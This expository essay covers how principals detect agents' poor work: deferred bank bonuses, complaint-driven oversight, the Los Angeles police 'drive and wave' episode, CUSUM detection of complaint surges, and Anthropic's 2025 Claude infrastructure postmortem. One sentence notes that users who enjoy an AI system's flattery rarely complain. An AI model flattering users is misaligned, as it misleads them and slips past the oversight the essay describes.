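Suppose also that careful work costs the employee the equivalent of £1,000, and that the employee discounts the future at 20 per cent a year and the bank at 5 per cent. To make care worthwhile, the promised bonus must be worth $£1{,}000/I(t)$ to the employee today. The bonus costs the bank $e^{0.15t}$ times that amount, because the bank discounts late payments less heavily than the employee does.

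| Time until the bonus is due | Informativeness | Worth to the employee today | Cost to the bank today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.01 | £80,500 | £81,500 |
| 1 year | 0.14 | £7,180 | £8,340 |
| 3 years | 0.36 | £2,760 | £4,330 |
| 4.6 years | 0.50 | £2,000 | £4,000 |
| 8 years | 0.70 | £1,430 | £4,750 |

A bonus that depends on one month of evidence costs about twenty times as much as one that depends on 4.6 years. After that, further waiting costs more than it saves. The general rule in the working paper is to wait until

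$$\frac{d \log I(t)}{dt} = \Delta_r,$$

which is when the evidence is improving, in percentage terms, only as fast as the cost of delay is growing.

Competition for the employee makes the best payment date earlier. If rival employers force the bank to offer a package worth £4,000, the bank needs an informativeness of only 0.25 to make care worthwhile. It reaches this after 1.9 years, at a cost of £5,330. Keeping the 4.6-year bonus and paying the missing £2,000 on the first day would cost more, at £6,000. When information arrives in bursts, the best contract may have two payment dates, but never more unless the agent dislikes risk. Agents who dislike risk should be paid on more dates and have to clear a higher hurdle at each later one.

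The working paper also includes an example in which early success is a bad sign. An agent can choose a short-term approach that succeeds half the time in every period, or the slower approach the principal wants. With one set of numbers from the paper, the slower approach succeeds a third of the time in the first period and five ninths of the time in the second. The strongest two-period evidence that the agent chose the slower approach is then a failure followed by a success, with $L = 0.325$. Two successes give $L = -0.35$, so rewarding them would encourage the short-term approach. Few employers would want a contract that pays for an early failure, since the agent could fail on purpose, a possibility the model excludes. But the example shows why a strong first quarter may be a poor reason for a bonus.

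### How long British banks wait

Real principals rarely know these rates, but British bank supervisors have published a rough estimate of how long bad decisions stay hidden. In October 2025 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and the Financial Conduct Authority set a minimum deferral period of four years for the bonuses of senior bankers and other staff whose decisions could put a bank at risk. The PRA's policy statement, *PS21/25* (2025), cites an internal analysis which found that about 70 per cent of the bad outcomes in recent years came to light within four years of the decision, but fewer than half within three.

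On these figures, more than 20 per cent of bad outcomes surfaced in the fourth year, compared with an average of less than 17 per cent a year in the first three. If the delay were exponential, the first year would have the most discoveries. Bad decisions at banks seem to stay hidden for a while and then surface in larger numbers, which makes the fourth year of waiting unusually valuable. One respondent to the regulators' consultation had proposed a three-year wait, arguing that most bad outcomes occur within that time.

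Until the change, the most senior bankers waited up to eight years to receive their full bonuses. In its news release (2025), the PRA says the shorter period is a way to cut red tape and keep Britain competitive, and that it leaves banks enough time to spot problems. But about 30 per cent of known bad outcomes took more than four years to emerge, and the true share is probably higher because the analysis can't include undiscovered ones. Banks have some protection against these late cases, because the PRA expects them to freeze unpaid bonuses during an investigation and they can use clawback to try to recover money already paid.

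### Penalties for a worker who may leave

A support worker is unlikely to have a bonus that runs for years, and may have left by the time a customer complains. Suppose the worker gains $g$ from each bad reply, mostly in time saved, and loses $P$ if a complaint about it arrives while they still work there. Only one failure in five ever leads to a complaint that reaches the manager. Those complaints arrive at a rate $\lambda = 1/30$ per day. The worker leaves at a rate $\rho = 1/60$ per day, which means staying 60 more days on average. The chance that a complaint arrives before the worker leaves is

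$$\int_0^\infty \lambda e^{-\lambda t}\,e^{-\rho t}\,dt = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\rho} = \frac{2}{3}.$$

The worker therefore pays the penalty for only $0.2 \times 2/3$, or about 13 per cent, of bad replies. To deter them, it must be at least

$$P = \frac{g}{0.2 \times \dfrac{\lambda}{\lambda+\rho}} = 7.5g.$$

For a worker who stays only 15 more days on average, the chance that the complaint arrives in time falls to one third and the penalty rises to $15g$. The penalty is $5g$ for a worker who never leaves. Impatience has the same effect as a shorter stay, because the worker's daily discount rate adds to $\rho$ in the formula.

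The formula also helps a manager decide whether to collect more complaints or collect them faster. For the 60-day worker, doubling the reporting rate to two in five halves the necessary penalty to $3.75g$, whereas instant complaints would reduce it only to $5g$. For the 15-day worker, doubling the reporting rate cuts the penalty to $7.5g$ and instant complaints cut it to $5g$, so faster reporting matters more when staff turnover is high.

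Deferred pay can penalise workers who have already left. If the company holds back some pay for 90 days after each reply, whether or not the worker stays, the worker loses it for 19 per cent of bad replies. The amount held back then needs to be only about $5.3g$, however soon the worker plans to leave. But honest workers also have to wait 90 days for part of their wages.

### Penalties that nobody can pay

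A penalty of $7.5g$ for one bad support ticket might be a few hours' wages. But if a banker gains £20,000 by approving a bad portfolio of loans, the same multiple is £150,000, which many people couldn't pay. In the models, a principal can punish only by withholding money it has promised, so it has to promise enough for the loss to matter. This is why the bank in the table offers a package worth £2,000 in return for £1,000 of effort. Hoffmann and colleagues note that a large enough penalty after the event would make deferral rules unnecessary, but a failed bank may have nothing left to pay it with. The principal may also be limited in how much it can promise. A 2017 draft of *Only Time Will Tell* by Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp shows that the best contract under such a cap pays for a wider range of records on more dates, instead of offering one very large prize for the best record. An AI system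 has no wages to withhold, so its developer would have to use later outcomes in training instead.

The principal must also keep to the agreement. Once the employee has done the work, an early settlement at a discount would suit both sides, because the employee wants money now more than the bank does. An employee who expects such a settlement has less reason to do the work carefully. Both versions of *Only Time Will Tell* deal with this by assuming that the principal can commit to the original contract.

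### Late outcomes have many causes

Even when an employee does careful work, a loan can default because the borrower falls ill or the economy goes into recession. In the loan example, a careful employee loses the 4.6-year bonus about 21 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for a careless one. The bonus therefore encourages care, but people who dislike risk would demand higher pay to accept the chance of losing it through bad luck. The problem is worse if a recession makes many loans default together, because the bank can't rely on luck averaging out over an employee's portfolio.

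The deterrence calculation changes for the same reason, since it assumed that good replies never lead to a penalty. If 5 per cent of good replies also lead to complaints that the manager blames on the worker, carelessness raises the chance of a complaint by only 15 percentage points. The penalty for the 60-day worker then has to rise from $7.5g$ to $10g$, and an honest worker loses an average of a third of $g$ on every reply. The manager could reduce this loss by reading each disputed reply before imposing a penalty, but reading replies this way could have caught some bad ones without waiting for a complaint.

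Waiting longer helps reviewers detect careless work only while it continues to fail at a different rate from careful work. If a software update in July makes every older set of instructions wrong, reviewers can no longer use complaints after that date to tell which instructions were already wrong in March.

### Principals who also gain from the early numbers

Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2022), in *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements*, consider a bank whose shareholders benefit from too much risk, whereas the principals discussed so far have mostly wanted to detect and discourage bad work. Lenders expect the government to rescue them if the bank fails, so they lend to it cheaply, and the shareholders don't bear the full cost of a failure. The shareholders therefore design pay that gives the bank's manager an incentive to take less care than society would want. In a 2021 summary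 of the paper, Hoffmann and colleagues argue that regulation is needed because bankers do what their shareholders want.

A deferral rule changes the manager's contract but not the shareholders' goals. In this model, a moderate delay reliably increases care only if the manager has good offers elsewhere. Those offers fix the value of the pay package, so the shareholders can get more care only by tying the bonus to a longer period of survival. Requiring later payment then makes low care more expensive without changing the cost of high care. Without such offers, the effect depends on how quickly evidence about the manager's work arrives. A very long delay always reduces care, because more care requires a bigger bonus and bigger bonuses cost more to defer.

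A clawback that applies only to bonuses adds nothing, since shareholders already make the deferred bonus depend on the bank surviving until the payment date. Shareholders can also move pay from bonuses into salary, which the rules don't cover. There is some sign of this in Britain, where the PRA describes a trend towards fixed pay and hopes the shorter deferral period will help reverse it.

Hoffmann and colleagues think regulators should first require shareholders to fund more of the bank with their own money, so that they lose more if it fails. They see pay rules as a supplement for cases where such capital requirements can't go far enough. A support desk has a similar problem if its manager is promoted for the tickets closed in June and has moved on before the complaints arrive in August. Holding back the worker's bonus would give that manager no reason to look for bad replies. The company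 would do better to charge the cost of reopened tickets to the manager who reported them as closed.

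## Who complains, and about what

A company can count reopened tickets only if customers come back, and those who do aren't a random sample. A customer who can't export her invoices will probably write in again, but one who received a refund she wasn't owed will keep quiet, even though that mistake also costs the company money. A principal who relies on complaints therefore needs to know which failures produce them.

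### Patrols and alarms

Political scientists distinguish two ways of supervising an agent. In *police-patrol oversight*, the principal inspects a sample of the work on its own initiative. In *fire-alarm oversight*, the principal waits for outsiders to complain before acting. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, used these terms to answer critics who thought that the United States Congress neglected its duty to supervise government agencies. They argued that Congress had sensibly chosen fire-alarm oversight over police-patrol oversight.

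A patrol takes up legislators' time, much of it spent on decisions that nobody minds. With an alarm, Congress only has to set up procedures for affected groups to object, and those groups take on the burden of watching the agency. They can also explain what went wrong, which helps when a law is so vague that legislators can't easily tell whether an agency has broken it. Cameron and Gordon (2021), in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, add that the prospect of an alarm may deter an agency from straying. If so, Congress may rarely intervene because there is little to correct.

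Fire-alarm oversight depends on complaints from the people an agency harms. According to Hall and Miler (2008), it assumes that disaffected interests will "invariably" sound the alarm. That is much more plausible for a trade association whose lawyers read every draft rule than for a million households that each lose a few dollars to the same rule. Legislators who want to be re-elected may not mind, since people who never notice a loss won't vote on it. Fire alarms can therefore suit legislators well while leaving many quality failures unreported.

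An alarm also has no effect until someone responds to it. Hall and Miler say that researchers know far less about when individual legislators step in than about the procedures meant to alert them. Congress does not rely on alarms alone, since its committees also spend considerable resources monitoring agencies, partly in response to complaints from dissatisfied groups (MacDonald and McGrath 2016).

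### When a complaint is informative

*Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) uses models to work out when expert officials will mislead legislators and when oversight is enough to stop them. Some scholars had assumed that officials would always mislead legislators, and others that oversight would always prevent it. In the models, legislators can adapt to the officials' greater expertise under some conditions, and delegation then produces more effective government. Under other conditions, delegating a decision is equivalent to giving it up. How much legislators learn depends partly on how difficult it is to alert them to a problem, which legislators can influence when they design the agency.

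Making it as easy as possible to complain isn't always best. In a 2003 paper on bureaucracies, the economist Canice Prendergast points out that if complaining is very hard, nobody complains, and if it takes almost no effort, everyone who was refused something complains. The principal learns nothing in either case. Suppose 10 of every 100 replies from the support desk are bad. If half the customers with a bad reply complain, along with 5 per cent of those with a good one, slightly more than half of all complaints concern bad replies. If the company then offers a voucher to everyone who complains, and all 100 customers do, only 10 per cent of the complaints concern bad replies. That is the same proportion as among all replies, so a complaint no longer makes it more likely that the reply was bad.

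The complainant's own interests matter too. Cameron and Gordon describe an example from American appeal courts, where three judges decide a case together. One judge's dissent can alert the Supreme Court that the other two have departed from its doctrine. But a 2014 analysis by Beim, Hirsch and Kastellec found that a judge with extreme views may dissent too often, over departures too small for the Supreme Court to want to correct. The Court may then start ignoring that judge's dissents, including the ones it would have wanted to act on.

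A complainant's motives matter less when the principal can easily check the evidence. Cameron and Gordon consider election challengers, who have every reason to look for an incumbent's failures and to exaggerate them. Voters can learn a lot from a challenger if they can verify the accusation with almost no effort. If they can't, the incumbent can call it fake, and voters will often disregard it. Similarly, a support manager can act on a screenshot of a missing menu item even if the customer who sent it is hoping for a discount.

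### Mistakes that please the customer

In *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency*, Prendergast (2003) models what happens when customers and the principal want different things. An official decides whether to give a customer some benefit, such as a medical procedure, a residence permit or a refund. The official has imperfect evidence about whether the customer should have it. The customer knows, and the principal can find out only by investigating. The official incurs a penalty if an investigation proves the decision wrong.

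Complaints reveal mistakes very well when the customer wants whatever is correct. For example, a customer who gets a bad answer about an invoice wants a good one, and so does the company. In the model, customers then complain about every mistake and nothing else, so the principal can investigate only the complaints.

Refunds are different because customers want them whether or not they are owed them. They will complain if the worker wrongly refuses a refund, but not if the worker wrongly grants one. Cameron and Gordon compare this to students who complain to a professor when a teaching assistant's grades are unexpectedly low, but never when they are unexpectedly high. The principal therefore hears only about the wrongful refusals, and the worker can avoid complaints by giving everyone a refund.

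Suppose that half of all refund requests are justified and that the worker judges correctly with probability $q$. The manager checks a share $r_c$ of complaints and a share $r_g$ of the refunds that the worker granted. A worker who thinks a request is unjustified and refuses it is wrong with probability $1-q$, in which case the customer complains. A worker who grants it anyway is wrong with probability $q$, but the manager discovers this only by happening to check that refund. The worker will honestly refuse only if

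$$(1-q)\,r_c \le q\,r_g.$$

In Prendergast's main example, checking becomes steadily more expensive as the manager does more of it. If a worker who is right 60 per cent of the time could be relied on to be honest, the manager should check every complaint, since each one reveals a mistake, and 40 per cent of granted refunds, since 40 per cent of them are mistakes. But under those checks, when the worker thinks a request is unjustified, the chance of a penalty is 40 per cent for refusing it and only 24 per cent for granting it, so the worker grants it. In this example, any worker who ever makes mistakes would do the same under the checks that would be best if the worker were honest.

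This version penalizes only proven mistakes, but rewarding good decisions as well doesn't remove the problem. Prendergast reports that a 2002 article of his tested this by letting an official's pay rise when an investigation confirms a decision and fall when it doesn't. Officials still want to avoid investigations, because complaints direct investigators to mistakes, which makes an investigation bad news on average.

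### How the principal adjusts

The manager has to either give up on getting the worker to take any care or make honest refusals safer and wrongly granted refunds riskier. Prendergast predicts four responses, all of which look like ordinary bureaucratic failings. The organisation ignores some justified complaints, inspects too many of the cases that nobody complained about, becomes biased against customers, and takes too long to decide. The table shows the first three for the worker who is right 60 per cent of the time.

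| | Best checks if honesty were guaranteed | Best checks that keep the worker honest |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints checked | 100% | 79% |
| Granted refunds checked | 40% | 53% |
| All requests checked | 40% | 42% |
| Mistakes corrected | 70% | 66% |
| Requests that end in a refund | 62% | 55% |

Every complaint in this model is justified, and the manager knows this but leaves a fifth of them unexamined. The manager checks more requests overall but corrects fewer mistakes. Customers as a group do worse than under the first set of checks, although more than 50 per cent of them still receive refunds and only 50 per cent deserve one.

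Delay helps because a worker who has gathered more evidence is less afraid of being wrong. At 80 per cent accuracy, the manager can check 95 per cent of complaints without tempting the worker to give in. The organisation therefore makes workers take longer over each decision than the improvement in accuracy alone would justify. Oddly, the same reasoning implies that the manager should ignore more of the complaints about bad workers, because they have more to fear from a complaint and so are more tempted to give in.

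Hiring offers another solution. In an earlier paper, *Selection and Oversight in the Public Sector*, Prendergast argues that agencies tend to hire people biased against the customers they serve, to make up for the difficulty of monitoring employees.

The model excludes nuisance complaints by assuming that investigations always find the truth. It also assumes that only the customer can complain, although other people may lose from a mistake in the customer's favour. Prendergast thinks the model fits best where those people don't know about the mistake or aren't organised enough to object, as when an insurer pays for an unnecessary operation and every policyholder's premium rises by a fraction of a penny. The model also requires the manager to stick to the plan of ignoring some complaints, which may be hard when an angry and obviously wronged customer is on the phone.

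An organisation may ignore complaints by design or because its managers are lazy or embarrassed, and the two would look much the same from outside. The extra inspections might distinguish them, since a lazy organisation has no reason to check more of the cases that nobody complained about.

### The Los Angeles police, 1998 to 2006

Police officers can avoid complaints by leaving suspects alone. Prendergast (2021), in *Drive and Wave*, studies whether officers in Los Angeles did so after their department changed how it handled complaints. In 1997 it became clear that members of an anti-gang squad in the Rampart area had committed serious crimes, including a bank robbery and the theft of cocaine from an evidence room. From 1998 the department's internal affairs division looked into every complaint against an officer.

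Complaints rose from 2,712 in 1997 to 6,965 in 1998 and 9,244 in 2000. The department removed an average of 13 officers a year between 1992 and 1997 and dismissed 60 in 1998. An officer couldn't be promoted or transferred while a complaint was open, even if it was unfounded, and the average investigation in 1999 took nearly nine months. In a survey that year, 80 per cent of officers said they feared punishment for an honest mistake.

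The backlog eventually became unmanageable. In November 2002 the department allowed commanding officers to decide that a complaint wouldn't lead to discipline, and it didn't publicise the change. Upheld complaints fell from 5,105 in 2002 to 2,929 in 2003.

Prendergast measures police activity by arrests per recorded crime. This rate fell by 40 per cent between 1998 and 2002 and was back at its 1998 level by 2006. For the more serious category of crimes, it fell by 29 per cent and then recovered about half of the loss. Narcotics arrests, which often depend on an officer seeing the crime and choosing to act, fell by 44 per cent between 1998 and 2001 and then recovered. Officers called their new practice of staying in the car "drive and wave".

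The consequences may have been severe. Homicides in the department's area rose by 49 per cent between 1998 and 2002 but didn't change in the areas policed by the Los Angeles county sheriff. Prendergast is cautious about this comparison because homicide trends in the two areas already differed before 1998.

An officer who drove past every suspect would have drawn very few complaints. If the chief had judged officers by complaints alone, the number of complaints would have become a proxy target, like closed tickets, and the hidden quality would have been the police work that no suspect wanted.

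### Other explanations for the fall in arrests

Arrests per crime at the sheriff's department stayed within 4 per cent of their 1998 level, and changed little even at the nine sheriff's stations surrounded by areas that the city police patrol. This suggests that crime itself had not changed in a way that made arrests harder. The city police's arrests fell and recovered in much the same way when Prendergast compared them with telephone calls to the police instead of recorded crimes, so the pattern probably wasn't caused by officers failing to record some crimes.

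The scandal could have made the public less willing to help the police, which is a reasonable explanation for part of the fall. It doesn't easily explain the recovery, because the public didn't know about the November 2002 rule change. After that change, use of force per serious crime rose by more than a third and street stops also rose, so officers were evidently confronting more people.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. When Prendergast compares individual stations, arrests per serious crime in the city fall by about 26 per cent relative to the sheriff's areas between 1999 and 2002. When he weights each station and type of crime by its number of crimes, the fall is only 12 per cent. The arrest data start in 1997, so nobody can check whether the rate was already changing before the first reform. Most of the fall came in 2000, two years after the new policy. Prendergast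 attributes the delay to slow investigations and the time officers needed to learn what had happened to their colleagues.

Comparisons with the sheriff's department also can't rule out other changes within the city police. New commanders or new tactics in late 2002 would have produced the same pattern, with arrests rising in the city but not in the sheriff's areas. Still, explaining the fall in arrests after 1998 would require a second coincidence of this kind, and the officers' accounts support Prendergast's explanation.

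The fall in arrests wasn't entirely bad for the public. Courts overturned more than 100 convictions because of the Rampart scandal, and some of the arrests that officers stopped making may have involved unlawful force. In Prendergast's model, more attention to suspects' complaints can make an officer stop using excessive force and keep working, but too much can make the same officer stop working. He suggests balancing suspects' complaints with stronger oversight on behalf of crime victims, perhaps by inspecting a random sample of unsolved cases.

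### From a failure to a useful complaint

For a failure to produce a useful complaint, the affected person has to notice it, connect it to the agent's work, have somewhere to report it, expect the report to make a difference, and not be pleased with the result. Suppose that 90 per cent of customers with a bad reply notice that something is wrong. Of these, 80 per cent realise that the support desk is responsible, 70 per cent of those find out where to complain, and 40 per cent of those think it worth the trouble. The reporting rate is

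$$0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.7 \times 0.4 \approx 0.20,$$

or one failure in five. A complaints form that everybody could find would raise it to 29 per cent. Convincing twice as many people that the company will respond would raise it to 40 per cent. If customers like the mistake, as with the refunds, neither improvement helps.

People often fail to notice poor work when they don't know what good work would have looked like. Only about a fifth of serious crimes in Los Angeles led to an arrest, so a burglary victim who heard nothing more couldn't tell whether the case had been neglected or was hard to solve. In the first quarter of 2005, the police department upheld 71 complaints against officers for neglecting their duty, and only nine concerned a failure to investigate properly. Harm that develops slowly is also easy to miss, as with the English eye patients whose hospital postponed their follow-up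 appointments. It is also easy to miss that a service is mediocre if it always has been.

Others notice the harm but can't tell who caused it. A murder victim's family can't know that a patrol car passed the killer a week earlier without stopping. A customer whose export fails may blame her accountant's software. This problem is worst when a failure only makes harm somewhat more likely, because then even an expert may not be able to tell which of the harmed people would otherwise have been fine.

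Agents can sometimes make it harder to complain. For example, a support worker can choose not to send the satisfaction survey to an angry customer. In a survey of 152 people who had complained about the Los Angeles police between 1997 and 1999, about a quarter said they had felt intimidated and discouraged from complaining. The survey couldn't include people who had been put off complaining altogether, so the problem was probably bigger than this figure suggests.

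People are also less likely to complain if they expect nobody to act. Only 22 per cent of people in the same survey believed the department had thoroughly investigated their complaint. Complaints more than tripled between 1997 and 2000, as the department began looking into all of them, which is consistent with people complaining more when they think someone will listen. But the scandal had also drawn attention to police misconduct, and Chicago Booth's *Inefficiency Is a Matter of Perspective* mentions that the department had made complaining easier, such as by accepting complaints online. Many officers also believed gang members were coordinating false complaints against them. The increase therefore doesn't show how much each cause contributed or how much misconduct there was.

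Failures that please the affected person are the hardest to hear about, because a better complaints procedure won't reveal them. Prendergast gives the example of cinema staff who let teenagers into films meant for adults. The manager can see that each customer paid for a ticket, but not how old they were, and no teenager will report the mistake. Users who enjoy flattery from an AI system also have little reason to complain. To find such failures, the principal has to look at cases where everyone seems satisfied, or hear from someone else who is worse off because of them, such as a parent.

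### Complaints that reached the department and changed little

Even when a person meets all these conditions, the complaint may go no further. After the November 2002 change, the Los Angeles police still received more than 5,000 complaints a year, nearly 90 per cent of them from the public. How the department treated a complaint depended heavily on its type. Prendergast combines the figures for the last quarters of 2006, 2007 and 2008.

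| Type of complaint | Usual source | Complaints | Upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racial profiling | Public | 150 | 0 |
| Discrimination | Public | 63 | 0 |
| Unauthorised force | Public | 821 | 8 |
| Discourtesy | Public | 1,061 | 33 |
| Preventable car collision | Department | 315 | 274 |
| Failure to pass a required test | Department | 133 | 107 |

These figures don't prove that the department ignored well-founded complaints, since an accusation of rudeness may be one person's word against another's and is harder to prove than a dented car or a failed test. But the difficulty of proof can't explain why the results changed so much. The department upheld 159 complaints of discourtesy in the first half of 2002 and only 112 in the three years from 2007 to 2009. The stated purpose of the new procedure was to remove minor and frivolous complaints, yet the most severe penalties fell the most.

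Upheld complaints fell by 63 per cent between 2002 and 2005, but the public sent in about as many complaints in 2005 as in 2003. Anyone who saw only the first figure might have concluded that officers were behaving much better.

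## How long a rise in complaints takes to stand out

People can also fail to act on complaints because they can't tell that there are more than usual. The support desk's manager took six weeks to see a pattern in the complaints about exporting invoices, although nobody had hidden anything from him. The first one had looked like a *baseline complaint*, the kind that arrives even when nothing new is wrong.

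A larger AI service, also hypothetical, handles 100,000 requests a day and normally averages 200 complaints. A faulty update then spoils 0.8 per cent of the answers, or 800 a day, and 1 per cent of the affected users report it, which raises the average to 208 complaints a day. If users complain independently of each other, the daily count follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean, or about 14 here. The count could easily be 215 on a normal day or 195 on a day with the fault, so one day's count isn't enough to detect the fault.

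### Adding up the surplus

The company could raise an alarm whenever one day's count exceeds a threshold. If it accepted one false alarm per 1,000 days, it would have to set the threshold at about 245 complaints, and the fault would take roughly five months to trigger an alarm. According to lecture slides from the University of the Aegean, this kind of rule ignores the evidence from preceding days, and adding up evidence over time reveals a small but persistent shift much faster. The British statistician E. S. Page published a test based on this idea in 1954, known as the cumulative sum test, or CUSUM.

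The test compares two explanations of each day's count $x$. Either complaints still average $\lambda_0 = 200$ a day, or a fault has raised the average to $\lambda_1 = 208$. To see which explanation the count favours, the test takes the probability of $x$ under the second, divides it by the probability under the first, and takes the logarithm. For a Poisson distribution the result is

$$x \ln\frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_0} - (\lambda_1 - \lambda_0) = 0.0392x - 8.$$

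This is zero at about 204 complaints. A higher count points towards a fault and a lower one towards a normal day. The test adds each day's result to a running total $S$, which it never allows to fall below zero:

$$S_n = \max\left(0,\; S_{n-1} + x_n \ln\frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_0} - (\lambda_1 - \lambda_0)\right).$$

Dividing by 0.0392 turns this into a sum that the company could do on paper. Each evening it adds the day's complaints to a running total and subtracts 204. If the result is negative, it resets the total to zero. If five days bring 195, 212, 221, 190 and 215 complaints, the total goes to 0, 8, 25, 11 and 22.

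Resetting the total to zero stops quiet periods from building up a negative total that would hide a later fault. Without the resets, the total would fall to about −400 over 100 normal days. The fault adds only about 4 a day, so the total would then take almost another 100 days to get back to zero.

The company raises the alarm when the total reaches a threshold, which depends on how many false alarms it will tolerate. To keep false alarms at least $\gamma$ days apart on average, a threshold of $\ln\gamma$ on the original scale is high enough. For 1,000 days, the threshold is 6.9, or a surplus of 176 complaints. Making false alarms much rarer adds fairly little delay, because the time between false alarms grows exponentially with the threshold while the detection delay grows only in proportion to it, as *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) notes.

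In *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution* (1971), Lorden asked which rule has the shortest worst-case delay for a given average time between false alarms. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, count this question among his fundamental contributions. Lorden showed that Page's test has close to the shortest possible delay when false alarms are very rare. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that the test is exactly optimal by Lorden's criterion, as *Asymptotically Optimal Change Detection for Unnormalized Pre- and Post-Change Distributions* (2024) recounts. Both results assume that the company knows the normal rate of complaints and the rate under the fault.

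### What the delay depends on

After the fault begins, $x$ averages $\lambda_1$, so the total rises by an average of $\lambda_1\ln(\lambda_1/\lambda_0) - (\lambda_1 - \lambda_0)$ a day. It has to reach $\ln\gamma$. The expected delay is therefore roughly

$$\frac{\ln\gamma}{\lambda_1\ln\dfrac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_0} - (\lambda_1 - \lambda_0)}.$$

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies the same theory to false statements in AI-generated text. It interprets the denominator as the amount of evidence each observation provides and the numerator as the amount needed to raise the alarm. In the example, each day provides 0.158 and the alarm needs 6.9, so detection takes about 44 days.

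That figure is on the high side. The formula becomes exact only as false alarms become extremely rare, and it overestimates the delay for small faults. With a threshold of 176 complaints, false alarms in the example would be more than 10,000 days apart. A standard correction suggests that the company could lower the threshold to about 112, still average 1,000 days between false alarms, and catch the fault in about 26 days. The simple formula is still useful for comparing faults of different sizes.

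| Share of requests affected | Extra complaints a day | Approximate delay | Bad answers before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 4 | 174 days | 70,000 |
| 0.8% | 8 | 44 days | 35,000 |
| 1.6% | 16 | 11 days | 18,000 |
| 4% | 40 | 1.8 days | 7,400 |
| 16% | 160 | 3 hours | 2,100 |

Halving the share of requests that a small fault affects roughly quadruples the time it takes to detect, so the smaller fault spoils more answers before anyone notices. The company would catch a fault in 16 per cent of requests on the first day, but a fault in 0.8 per cent would spoil more than sixteen times as many answers before it was caught. Someone who judged an update only by the share of requests it affected would wrongly think the larger fault was more dangerous, unless its bad answers were much worse.

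Each row assumes a test tuned to a fault of that size, but the company can't know the size in advance. The test tuned to 208 complaints a day would take about 27 hours to catch the fault in 16 per cent of requests, instead of three. A test tuned only to the large fault would practically never catch the small one, because its total falls on any day with fewer than 272 complaints. The company would do better to run several tests side by side and accept a few more false alarms.

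Under the formula, encouraging complaints can shorten or lengthen the delay, depending on which complaints increase. If a simpler form doubles the number of reports from users with bad answers without changing baseline complaints, the delay in the main example falls from 44 days to 11. If it doubles both, the delay falls to 22 days. A voucher for everyone who complains might double baseline complaints without increasing reports of the fault, and the delay would then rise to 87 days.

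All these figures measure the delay from when the extra complaints begin to arrive, so they cover the full delay only if affected users complain at once, as someone who receives a garbled answer might. If a customer notices a problem with her invoices only when she needs them 40 days later, the delay is 40 days longer.

### Complaints that come in waves

Real complaints rarely arrive as evenly as in the example. One angry post can prompt a hundred complaints, and many companies receive more on Mondays than on Sundays. The variance of the daily count is then higher than its mean, which statisticians call overdispersion. *Control Charts for Poisson Counts based on the Stein-Chen Identity* (2023) describes it as the most common way counts depart from the Poisson distribution.

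Suppose the standard deviation in the example is 28 complaints a day, not 14. Each day's count then carries only about a quarter as much evidence, and the 44 days become nearly six months. If the company doesn't realise this and keeps its threshold at 176, it will get a false alarm about every four months. In simulations for physics experiments, *Bayesian Superiority in On/Off analysis* (2026) also found that all the tests it tried that assumed Poisson counts gave more false alarms once the overdispersion was large enough.

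Laub, El Karoui and colleagues (2020), in *Quickest detection in practice in presence of seasonality*, ran Page's test on real half-hourly call counts from a French insurer's call centre, looking for increases of 20 per cent. They first used a single average rate for all opening hours and set the threshold to give about one false alarm a year. The centre was open all day on weekdays but only in the morning on Saturdays, so nearly every weekday was at least 20 per cent busier than the average. The test's running total stayed above the threshold about 80 per cent of the time.

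They then predicted the calls for each half-hour from the month, the day of the week, recent holidays and the long-term trend. This worked much better. Calls surged after the centre appeared to close on a Friday afternoon in October 2018, and the test detected the surge early enough for managers to bring in staff for the next week or two. But Laub and colleagues say that such successes were rare. More often, a morning surge was over by the time the alarm sounded, as on 15 June 2018.

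Short surges matter less to a company looking for a fault, since a fault usually lasts until someone fixes it. Growth in traffic is harder to deal with, because a 4 per cent rise in the example brings 8 more complaints a day, as many as the fault in 0.8 per cent of requests would produce. The company therefore has to track complaints per request, and even that rate will change if new customers are fussier than old ones or ask harder questions.

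### Claude in August and September 2025

The 0.8 and 16 per cent in the example come from a real case, though the traffic and complaint figures don't. Between August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's computing infrastructure made some answers from its Claude models worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives the dates.

The first fault began on 5 August. It sent about 0.8 per cent of requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming version that could read much longer texts. Users began to report worse answers in early August, but Anthropic had trouble telling these reports apart from normal variation in feedback.

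Two more faults followed on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally made a model pick words or characters that didn't belong in the answer, such as Thai script in a reply to an English question or an obvious syntax error in code. The other came from a bug in the software that prepares Claude to run on Google's chips and could make a model discard the most likely next word. A workaround for a related problem had been hiding this bug since December 2024. Engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had solved the underlying problem.

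On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers sent many more requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the first fault affected 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30 per cent of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Anthropic released a routing fix on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began, and finished installing it on its own platform by 16 September. It reversed the change that caused the stray characters on 2 September, and fixed the third fault model by model between 4 and 12 September.

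By late August, reports had grown and persisted enough for Anthropic to open an investigation. That took about three weeks, which is in the same range as the example, but the comparison is limited because Anthropic doesn't say how many complaints it received, and two more faults may have been adding to them by then. If the first fault had remained the only one and stayed at 0.8 per cent, it might have lasted longer.

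Anthropic gives several reasons for the delay. Its evaluations didn't pick up what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from a single mistake. It also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Privacy rules limited when engineers could look at conversations, especially ones that users hadn't submitted as feedback, so they often couldn't see the bad answers they needed to reproduce. The company noticed a spike in negative reports on 29 August but didn't immediately connect it with that day's change to the servers, because the change was routine.

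The reports also contradicted each other, because the three faults had different symptoms and affected different models and platforms. Once the system had sent a user to a wrong server, it tended to send their follow-up messages there too, so a few users were badly affected while others noticed nothing. Complaints about such concentrated harm can be very convincing, but they are also easy to dismiss as one person's bad luck.

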